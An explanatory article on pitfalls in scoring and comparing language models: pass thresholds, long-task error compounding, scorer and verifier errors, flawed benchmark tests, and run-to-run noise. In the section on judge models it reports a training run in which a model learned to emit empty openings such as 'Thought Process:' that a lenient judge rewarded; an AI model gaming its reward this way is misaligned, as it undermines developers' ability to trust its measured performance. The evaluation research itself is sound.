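A judge model might mark essays out of 100 and pass those that score at least 70. Cut-offs on translation quality work the same way. In Alpay and Alakkad's worked example, the pass mark is 0.9, so a rise in quality from 0.889 to 0.900 turns a fail into a pass.

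A model's outputs vary in quality, so a benchmark usually reports the share of outputs that reach the cut-off. How sharply this share responds to an improvement depends on the spread of quality. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the cut-off is 70, and the mean rises from 66 to 74:

| Standard deviation of quality | Pass rate at a mean of 66 | Pass rate at a mean of 74 |
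|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 20 | 42.1% | 57.9% |

The mean improves by eight points in every row, but the pass rate rises by 95, 38 or 16 points. A model with very consistent outputs can therefore appear to acquire an ability suddenly, because nearly all its outputs cross the passing threshold at once.

Moving the cut-off can also reverse a ranking. Take two models with a mean quality of 72, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other with 20. At a cut-off of 70, the consistent model passes 84% of the time and the variable one 54%. At a cut-off of 80, the consistent model almost never passes, while the variable one still passes 34% of the time. If the cut-off has no practical meaning, a maintainer should publish the pass rate at several neighbouring values, or the distribution of grades itself.

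### Averaging over items of different difficulty

Suppose each item has a difficulty threshold on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model solves the item if its ability is at or above that threshold. Then:

benchmark score = number of thresholds at or below the model's ability ÷ number of items

When a model's ability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, its score rises by the share of thresholds in that interval. If 100 thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 1, five of them lie in the interval and the score rises by 5 points. If 60 of the 100 lie there, the same improvement raises the score by 60 points.

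Most benchmark curves look smooth because a broad benchmark draws its items from many subjects and authors, so their thresholds are spread out. A benchmark built from one template, such as multiplying pairs of four-digit numbers, has thresholds close together, so its score is much more likely to jump.

Mixing answer lengths has the same smoothing effect. Compare a benchmark in which every answer has 20 parts with one split equally among answers of 1, 5, 20 and 100 parts:

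| Accuracy per part | All answers have 20 parts | Equal mix of 1, 5, 20 and 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 40% |
| 95% | 36% | 52% |
| 99% | 82% | 78% |

The uniform benchmark rises by 70 points and the mixed one by 38, although the accuracy per part is identical. Someone comparing the two curves might wrongly conclude that the first benchmark measures an ability that emerges abruptly and the second measures one that develops slowly.

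A smooth overall trend can also hide abrupt changes in individual skills. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao describes a theoretical model in which a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those it needs most often. A few skills are common and many are rare. Each newly learned skill removes only a small part of the network's overall error, so that error declines smoothly, but the score on a test of any single skill rises suddenly.

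When a benchmark combines easy and hard items, the total score can hide improvement on the hard ones. Suppose the items are split evenly, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on the easy half while rising from 10% to 20% on the hard half. The total stays at 50%. If accuracy on the hard half then rises to 60% while the easy half stays at 80%, the total climbs to 70%. The curve looks like stagnation followed by a breakthrough, although accuracy on the hard items was improving all along. Plotting a separate curve for each half would show this.

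A single ability scale is a simplification, because real models don't pass the thresholds in a fixed order, and a newer model may fail items that an older one solved. A net gain of five items out of 100 could consist of 12 gained and seven lost. The number of flips in each direction shows how much has changed even when the average is stable.

### Small gains per step in long tasks

An AI agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps, and one uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing a task of L steps is again p^L. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

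L = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

They state the two assumptions behind it, that accuracy per step is constant and independent and that the model never corrects itself. The table applies both formulas:

| Accuracy per step | 10-step tasks completed | 50-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 34 steps |
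| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% adds only one point to the score on a single-step benchmark, but it halves the error rate and roughly doubles the length of task that the agent can complete half the time. Each further doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy. Moving from 64 steps to 128 requires accuracy per step to rise from 98.92% to 99.46%, and moving from 128 to 256 requires a rise to 99.73%. The illusion in the paper's title is that returns seem to diminish on short tasks, even though they can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks completed.

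To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. The models had to look up the words they were given and keep a running total, so they didn't need outside knowledge or a plan. The researchers then searched for the longest list each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

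If every step were equally reliable, these lengths would imply one error in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, and even 1,000 items could hardly distinguish them. On a list of 432 words, they would succeed about 96%, 80% and 45% of the time. A long task scored all-or-nothing can therefore show differences between very reliable models more clearly than a test of single steps.

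### Does accuracy per step stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy per step often falls as a task goes on. In a version of their task with one word per turn and no written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but had fallen below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the lower the accuracy on the 100th turn, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models without a reasoning mode were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was free of errors, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

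Self-conditioning lowers the average accuracy per step, but it cannot lower the chance of a run with no mistakes, because it begins only after the first mistake. Long inputs, however, can make a model less accurate as a run continues, even if it has made no mistakes. If accuracy falls steadily from 99% to 97% over 50 steps, the chance of a run with no mistakes is about 36%, compared with 61% at a constant 99%.

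*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured the success of nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks at several task lengths. Of three candidate curves, p^L fitted best for 28 of the 36 model-task pairs. In most of the other eight, success rates held steady and then dropped abruptly. Yet in the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, so a good fit to p^L does not prove that accuracy per step is constant.

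Extrapolating from short tasks is therefore risky. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run at two and four steps and in 87% of runs at eight. Under p^L, doubling the length squares the success rate, which predicts 76% at 16 steps. The measured rate was 13%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 67% at eight steps to 27% at 16, compared with a prediction of 45%. The published rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each figure, so chance could explain the discrepancy for DeepSeek-V3 but almost certainly not the larger one for Qwen2.5-72B.

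Khanal and colleagues also report that success falls faster than p^L predicts, but their evidence is mixed. They predicted success on medium tasks by squaring the rate on short tasks, and success on long tasks by raising it to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B on long tasks, this rule predicts 33%, and the measured rate was 22%. Across all ten models, however, the rule overestimates success for six on medium tasks and only two on long tasks. For Mistral 24B on long tasks, it predicts 30%, and the measured rate was 63%. They explain the shortfalls by saying that one error makes further errors likely, but errors that follow a first error cannot reduce the number of error-free runs. The shortfalls could instead come from later steps being less reliable, or from a wrong guess about how many steps a long task contains.

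Counting the steps is itself difficult. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas programming tasks of similar duration need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, average subtask credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A forecast based on human working time would not predict that difference.

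Late-2026 models also do worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event has to trigger the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Reliability over many steps therefore depends on both the model and the software it runs in, and a benchmark should report both.

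### Failure rates per minute of human work

When nobody can count the steps, the time a person needs for the task can stand in for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to results from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate is:

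success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the task length squares the success rate. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 80% success on tasks of 19 minutes and 99% success on tasks of less than a minute. METR's estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

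In February 2026 Ord changed position and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 160 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 36% on 80-minute tasks and 25% on 160-minute tasks. If all the tasks shared one constant failure rate, the second figure would be 36% squared, or 13%. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as it works, but its successes at 160 minutes come almost entirely from the easier half of the tasks.

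Running each task more than once helps separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2t, however much the tasks differ. If the rate rises during a task, the single run has that same chance of success at a length shorter than 2t. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length.

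Ruiqi Zhao applied the test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a declining failure rate for any model. In one of METR's two data releases, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. In the other, they pointed to a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but for none of the ten when the analysis included only tasks whose length was measured by timing people. Even clear evidence of a rising rate could mean either that the agent becomes less reliable as it works or that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

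The paper also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if outcomes were independent. An average success rate of 50% on hour-long tasks may therefore mean that the agent consistently completes about half of them and fails the rest. To measure reliability per step, a maintainer needs versions of the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each.

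## Checking the scorer before comparing models

The formulas for thresholds and long tasks assume that the scorer makes no mistakes. Real scorers mark some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, and both count as scorer errors. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the scorer misses a share m of its correct answers and accepts a share w of its wrong ones, then:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × w

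Suppose two models each solve 80% of the items and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. If the scorer rejects 2% of the first model's correct answers and 30% of the second's, perhaps because the second model uses an unusual format, the models score 78.4% and 56%. A significance test would not reveal the problem because it accounts only for random variation, whereas the scorer misreads that format every time.

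If m and w are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − w. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same unless m + w is at least 1. The greater danger is that the scorer makes more errors on one model's outputs than on another's.

### Extraction and equivalence

A scorer can mark a correct answer wrong at two points. In an extraction failure, the scorer picks out the wrong text or finds no answer at all. In an equivalence failure, it finds the answer but doesn't treat it as equal to the reference answer, as when it rejects 0.5 because the reference is 1/2.

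*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes how the scorer for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, missed some mathematics answers and misread others until the maintainers replaced it. The prompt for the mathematics items included five worked examples ending "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", and the old scorer searched for that sentence. If a model ended with "So it's 1/9" or put its answer in a box, the scorer found nothing and gave 0. It also failed to read intervals, matrices and "100%", and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

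A scorer needs the question's context to treat some answers as equivalent, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes, or the angles 0.5π and 90°. Accepting 0.333333 for 1/3 requires a tolerance for rounding, which can also let in wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a scorer that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. It would accept 39,999 for 40,000, which is a mistake if the question asks for an exact count.

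### Rescoring 3,751 models

In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard with Math-Verify, a new program that recognises more ways of stating an answer and compares expressions algebraically. On the 1,324 hard problems in the mathematics section, the models got credit for 61 more on average, a rise of nearly 5 percentage points.

The old scorer's errors had affected some models and subjects much more than others. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, because these models usually put their answers in a box. If Math-Verify's figures are right, the old scorer had missed nearly two-thirds of DeepSeek's correct answers. Gains were largest in algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices.

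On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other tasks, some models rose 200 places or more, but the top four stayed the same. The mathematics ranking changed more, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. Someone choosing a model for mathematics could easily have picked a worse one, even though the problem didn't affect which model ranked best overall.

### One set of outputs, three scorers

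*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* separates the effects of extraction and equivalence more clearly, because it applies several scorers to identical outputs. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) covers two Qwen3 models, which each answered the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark eight times:

| Scorer | Where it looks for the answer | How it compares answers | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
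|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | After "Answer:" near the end | Matching text after normalisation | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| B | After "Answer:", then in a box | Matching text after normalisation | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| C | Math-Verify's default rules | Algebraic equivalence | 96.35% | 94.53% |

The prompt specified a last line beginning with "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in training to box its final answer and often wrote only the box. Accepting boxed answers as well raised Qwen3-8B's score by 59.6 points. Switching from scorer B to scorer C, which accepts equivalent forms such as 2√2 for √8 and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)², added another 18.2 points.

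The article attributes those 18.2 points to equivalence, although scorer C also has different extraction rules. The attribution is probably mostly right, because moving from B to C added only 2.5 points on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number and equivalent forms are rare.

The choice of scorer determines which model looks better. Qwen3-14B leads by 16.5 points under scorer A, while Qwen3-8B leads by 6.4 under scorer B and by 1.8 under scorer C.

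Comparisons of a model before and after training can go wrong in the same way. In the article's experiment, training Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly cut its average output on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050. It also changed how the model wrote its answers, with less LaTeX formatting and more answers on the "Answer:" line that the prompt requested.

| Scorer | Before training | After training | Change in points |
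|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
| B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
| C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |

Most of the 66-point gain under scorer A comes from the change of format. So does most of the loss under scorer C, because Math-Verify's default rules could not parse words or option letters on an "Answer:" line without a box. A fourth scorer that parses both formats recovered 3.23 points for the trained model and at most 0.73 for the original. Under this scorer, training lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 points, a small loss given that it cut output length by more than half.

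### When training teaches the format

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, looked for this effect in publicly released models that had been trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. Developers often report that such models also improve in other subjects. On one science question, a model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before the training and with B in a box afterwards. Both answers are correct, but a scorer that accepts only boxed answers credits only the second.

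On 500 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, that scorer showed a 30.6-point gain from training. Lyu's own scorer, which reads answers in a box or in the text, showed a gain of 9.8 points. A third scorer, which also picks up option letters elsewhere in the text, showed a gain of 1.0, and a fourth, which looks for an "Answer:" line, showed a loss of 1.8.

Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, 82% of the gain on multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics disappeared under Lyu's scorer. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the same outputs. But for a pair with 32 billion parameters, it was only about 2%. The larger model put its answers in a box when asked, even before the training.

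Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some scorers to benchmarks on which the scorers' developers had not used them, so the 82% is not an estimate for published results. Still, it shows that a format change alone can produce most of an apparent gain in knowledge.

### Is it the prompt or the scorer?

Scorer errors may also explain why models seem sensitive to the wording of a prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the models ranked in the same order under different templates. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and averages about 0 for unrelated ones.

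For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the model rankings from different templates was 0.30 when the scorer compared the options' probabilities, and 0.92 when a judge model read written answers. With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates ranked the models in the same order.

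Scoring by option probabilities skips the written answer, so this comparison changed both the scorer and the way the models answered. Some of the improvement may come from letting the models write their answers. The improvement was less complete on the other multiple-choice benchmarks. For the same four models, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond.

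Hua and colleagues report that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge varied across templates by 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.005. These figures can't both be right. If 12 values span a range of 0.17, their standard deviation is at least 0.035, even if the ten values between the extremes all lie exactly in the middle. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the error is probably a misplaced decimal point.

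MATH, a set of competition problems, allows a fairer comparison because both scorers evaluate written answers. A rule-based scorer that simplifies expressions and checks equivalence did about as well as the judge model, with a correlation of 0.959 compared with 0.965.

Some sensitivity to prompts remains even with reliable scoring. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Hua and colleagues emphasise the 73% that stayed the same, but in a benchmark that uses a single template, the choice of template could still flip the result on many items.

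### Scorer error or coarse scoring?

Math-Verify and the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* still score every answer 1 or 0, so the rescoring studies are evidence of harm from scorer errors, not from all-or-nothing scoring itself.

To tell the two problems apart, a maintainer can ask whether a careful person who could only mark answers right or wrong would have given a different mark. If so, the scorer needs repair. If the person would also have given 0, but the answer still has some value to a user, the scale is too coarse, and repairing the scorer won't help.

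Scores with partial credit can also be wrong because of scorer error. One common scorer for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, gives credit for each word shared with the reference answer. "Fifty years" gets only 0.5 when the reference is "50 years", although it is correct.

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies the effect of scorer errors when an answer has many parts. Suppose a form has 20 fields and the scorer independently rejects 1% of correct entries. A perfect model would average 99% if each field earned separate credit, but about 82% (0.99²⁰) if every field had to pass.

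### Is following the format part of the task?

There is a reasonable case for a strict scorer. The Qwen3 prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", and a model that gave only a boxed answer did not follow the instruction. If another program will read that line, a correct answer elsewhere in the output is useless. For someone building such a system, scorer A's 18.55% is a better guide than scorer C's 96.35%.

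But this defence applies to only some of the lost answers. The prompt did not tell Qwen3 to write 1/2 instead of 0.5, and few users need an answer to end with "I hope it is correct". After training, when Qwen3 followed the requested format more closely, scorer C marked it down for doing so.

A benchmark can publish both the share of answers that are correct and the share that are correct and in the requested format. A single strict score doesn't distinguish a model that can't do algebra from one that writes its answer on the wrong line, and these faults need very different fixes.

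Excluding unreadable outputs from the score is worse than counting them as wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 outputs on one task were readable. Both were correct, so a scorer that ignores the other 998 gives the model 100%. On another task, giving unreadable outputs the worst possible mark instead of excluding them lowered scores by up to 85.4 points.

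### Errors by rules and by judge models

Developers also use scorers to reward models during training, where the scorers are usually called verifiers. Research on verifiers shows how often each type makes mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers, including Math-Verify, on mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four datasets.

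The rules missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write. This can hide progress. Suppose an older model solves 80% of the items and the scorer recognises 98% of its correct answers, while a newer model solves 84% and the scorer recognises 92%. The older model scores 78.4% and the newer one 77.3%.

Rules made for mathematics do much worse in other subjects. *General-Reasoner* (2025) sampled 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and a verifier based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them. Gemini may have been wrong about some of the rejected answers, but the disagreements were most common for lists and phrases, which a program for comparing formulas handles badly.

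Judge models can handle such answers, but they tend to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If those rates applied equally to two models whose true accuracies differed by 10 points, the measured gap would be about 9 points with the rule-based verifier and 5 with the judge.

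Some judges even accept outputs that contain no answer. Llama-3-70B marked single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" correct 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time. Few ordinary benchmark outputs look like this, but a model can learn to produce them if its developers use such a judge in training. In one training run, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

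A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the kind of mistakes it makes. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on about 4,000 science and mathematics answers that experts had marked. In one setting, the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B agreed with the experts on 91.1% of answers, and xVerify-8B-I, which was trained specifically to check answers, agreed on 90.1%. But on mathematics, Qwen3-14B accepted 80% of the correct answers and xVerify-8B-I only 56%.

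A scorer can combine the methods by applying the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a judge model. Huang and colleagues found that this accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, while over 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its judgments. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models the same items under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated one instruction unchanged to measure how often each judge disagreed with itself. Rewording the instruction lowered agreement more than repeating it did, by 5.7 points on factual statements and 18.1 points on one-to-five ratings of summaries.

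Bellibatlu and colleagues present this as a response to *Flaw or Artifact?*, since a judge that removes one source of prompt sensitivity may introduce another. The objection is sound, but the effect may not be as large in that paper's setup. Bellibatlu and colleagues' judges had to determine whether a statement was true, whereas those in *Flaw or Artifact?* compared an answer with a reference answer, which is easier. When Hua and colleagues replaced the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, the average accuracy of all seven models changed by less than one point.

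### Faulty tests and reference answers

A perfect comparison still gives the wrong result if the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and that 62% of a sample of database-query items had annotation errors. Changing the scorer doesn't fix these errors if the new scorer relies on the same references.

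In programming benchmarks, the tests serve as the reference. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, each asking a model to fix a reported problem in a real Python project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and 59.4% of the audited items had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

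For 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details that were not in the description, so they rejected working solutions. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that is not in the description, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to choose it. For another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult items that OpenAI chose to audit. That is 82 items, or about 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 unaudited items may also have flaws. The research group Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed", according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

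If no model could pass the 82 flawed items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best result OpenAI cites, 80.9%. But models can pass some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. Overly strict tests therefore favour models trained on the original solution over those that can only produce a different valid solution.

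OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

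### A checking procedure

Scorer errors are easy to find if the maintainer saves every raw output, since rescoring doesn't require running the models again. The best place to start is a sample of failures from each model, including outputs in which the scorer found no answer. Whoever reads the sample should not know which model wrote which output.

Suppose a model fails 200 of 1,000 items, and the reader finds that 10 of 50 sampled failures are correct. The scorer has then wrongly failed about 40 items, which lowers the model's score by about 4 points. If the reader finds no mistakes in the 50, the error rate among failures could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence), or about 12 items.

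Some passes are worth reading too, because extraction can also produce undeserved credit. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gives the example of an output that contains a candidate answer of 50, a check of that candidate, and a final answer of 42. An extractor that takes the first answer returns 50, so the scorer marks the output correct if the reference answer is 50.

When every model scores very low, the scorer may be at fault. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), the scorer accepted only 8 or 9 of each model's 96 numerical answers to tax-law questions. Correcting the scorer raised this to between 87 and 91, with the same outputs and reference answers.

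The next step is to rescore all the saved outputs with a different kind of scorer, such as a judge model if the first scorer uses rules. The reader can then focus on the outputs where the two scorers disagree. Two judge models are a weaker check on each other because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

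Repairing a scorer may change the gap between models without changing their order. On another benchmark in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 accepted cases to 4, out of 300. In *MagTrace* (2026), a benchmark on magnetic materials, dozens of repairs raised the scores but left the order unchanged. The benchmark's developers made the last five repairs after reading answers from the full system they were testing. Such late changes can unintentionally favour one system, so *MagTrace* also gives the scores without them.

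Finally, every row in a table of results needs the same scorer. If the original Qwen3-8B were scored with scorer A and the trained model with scorer C, training would seem to raise the score by 74 points, while swapping the scorers would make it seem to lower it by 11. The scorer's settings must match too. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, two configurations of the same library gave different results for half of a set of correct answers written in different forms.

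But using one scorer throughout is not enough. Scorer A gave a gain of 66 points with the same rules in both rows, and only a second scorer showed that most of the gain came from a change of format.

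## Testing whether a gap between two models is real

Even with a sound scorer, the worse of two models can score higher by chance. On a test of 30 problems, such as one year of AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so one answer changing between right and wrong can create or remove a 3.3-point lead.

Chance can affect the gap between two models in two ways. A model may answer the same item differently from one run to the next, and the lower-scoring model might have scored higher on another set of equally suitable items. Wang calls the first prediction noise and the second data noise. Repeating a run on the same items measures only prediction noise.

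### Why repeated runs disagree

Many flips begin with a near tie, as in the earlier example, where token 49 had a probability of 0.48 and token 43 had 0.46. Under sampling, a new random seed (the starting value for the random draws) can easily change which token the decoder picks. Greedy decoding should always pick 49, but rounding errors can reverse the order of two candidates this close.

Computers round every intermediate sum, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When a graphics processor (GPU) handles several prompts as a batch, the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Rounding errors are larger in number formats that keep fewer bits of each number's fraction. The widely used BF16 format keeps 7, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23.

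Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, ran a small Qwen model in FP16 on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. Repeating the single-text run changed nothing, so the batch size was responsible. At all 62 positions, the leading token had been at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Only 4.3% of all positions had a gap that small. The tokens 49 and 43 in the example are that close. In a comparison of formats, batching changed 320 tokens in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

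The effect also disappeared at some text lengths. In BF16 with batches of eight, batching changed the gap between the top two tokens at about half the positions in 384-token texts, but at none in 512-token texts. A maintainer who checks only one length could wrongly conclude that the set-up always gives the same answers.

A single changed token can have a large effect in a long answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 combinations. The percentage of heads in 30 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so greedy decoding, which is supposed to be deterministic, varied as much as sampling could. In FP32 the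 accuracy was identical on all 12 combinations, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time.

### How much scores vary between runs

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the range between the lowest and highest scores, because the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Several published gains for small reasoning models were no larger than the spread between runs of the original model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests.

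Averaging a model's score over n runs divides its standard deviation by about √n. For AIME 2024, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gives standard deviations of 1.8 points with 16 runs, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 samples per problem, and treats gaps of a point or less as noise. That threshold is too low, because the standard deviation of the gap between two averages is √2 times that of either one, here 1.0 to 1.7 points. A 2-point gap could easily be chance too.

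Scores on larger benchmarks vary less between runs, but the variation is still not negligible. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help, and runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

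An average score can hide how much results on individual items vary between runs. In one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of items per run. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of items at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would solve about 37% in some attempts but not others.

Even perfectly repeatable scores don't establish that one model is better. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret video, found standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds, but warns against using these deviations to compare models because every run used the same items. Wang describes two models whose answers never change between runs and who get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Another 100 questions could reverse that order. Measuring run-to-run variation is enough only if those particular questions are all that matters, as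 in a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

### Net change and total flips

When two models answer the same items, a maintainer can count how many items changed in each direction:

net change = (wrong to right − right to wrong) ÷ number of items

total flips = (wrong to right + right to wrong) ÷ number of items

Suppose a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, and tests both versions on 1,000 items:

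| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 640 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 250 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, while 110 items, or 11%, flip. The same fall could come from 10 flips, all from right to wrong, or from 510 flips, 260 from right to wrong and 250 from wrong to right. The two accuracies alone don't show which case occurred, although the cases call for different conclusions.

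### The paired standard error

The standard error of a gap is the amount by which it would typically vary if someone repeated the comparison with new items and new runs. If f is the share of items that flip and d is the net change, both as fractions, then for N items:

paired standard error = √((f − d²) ÷ N)

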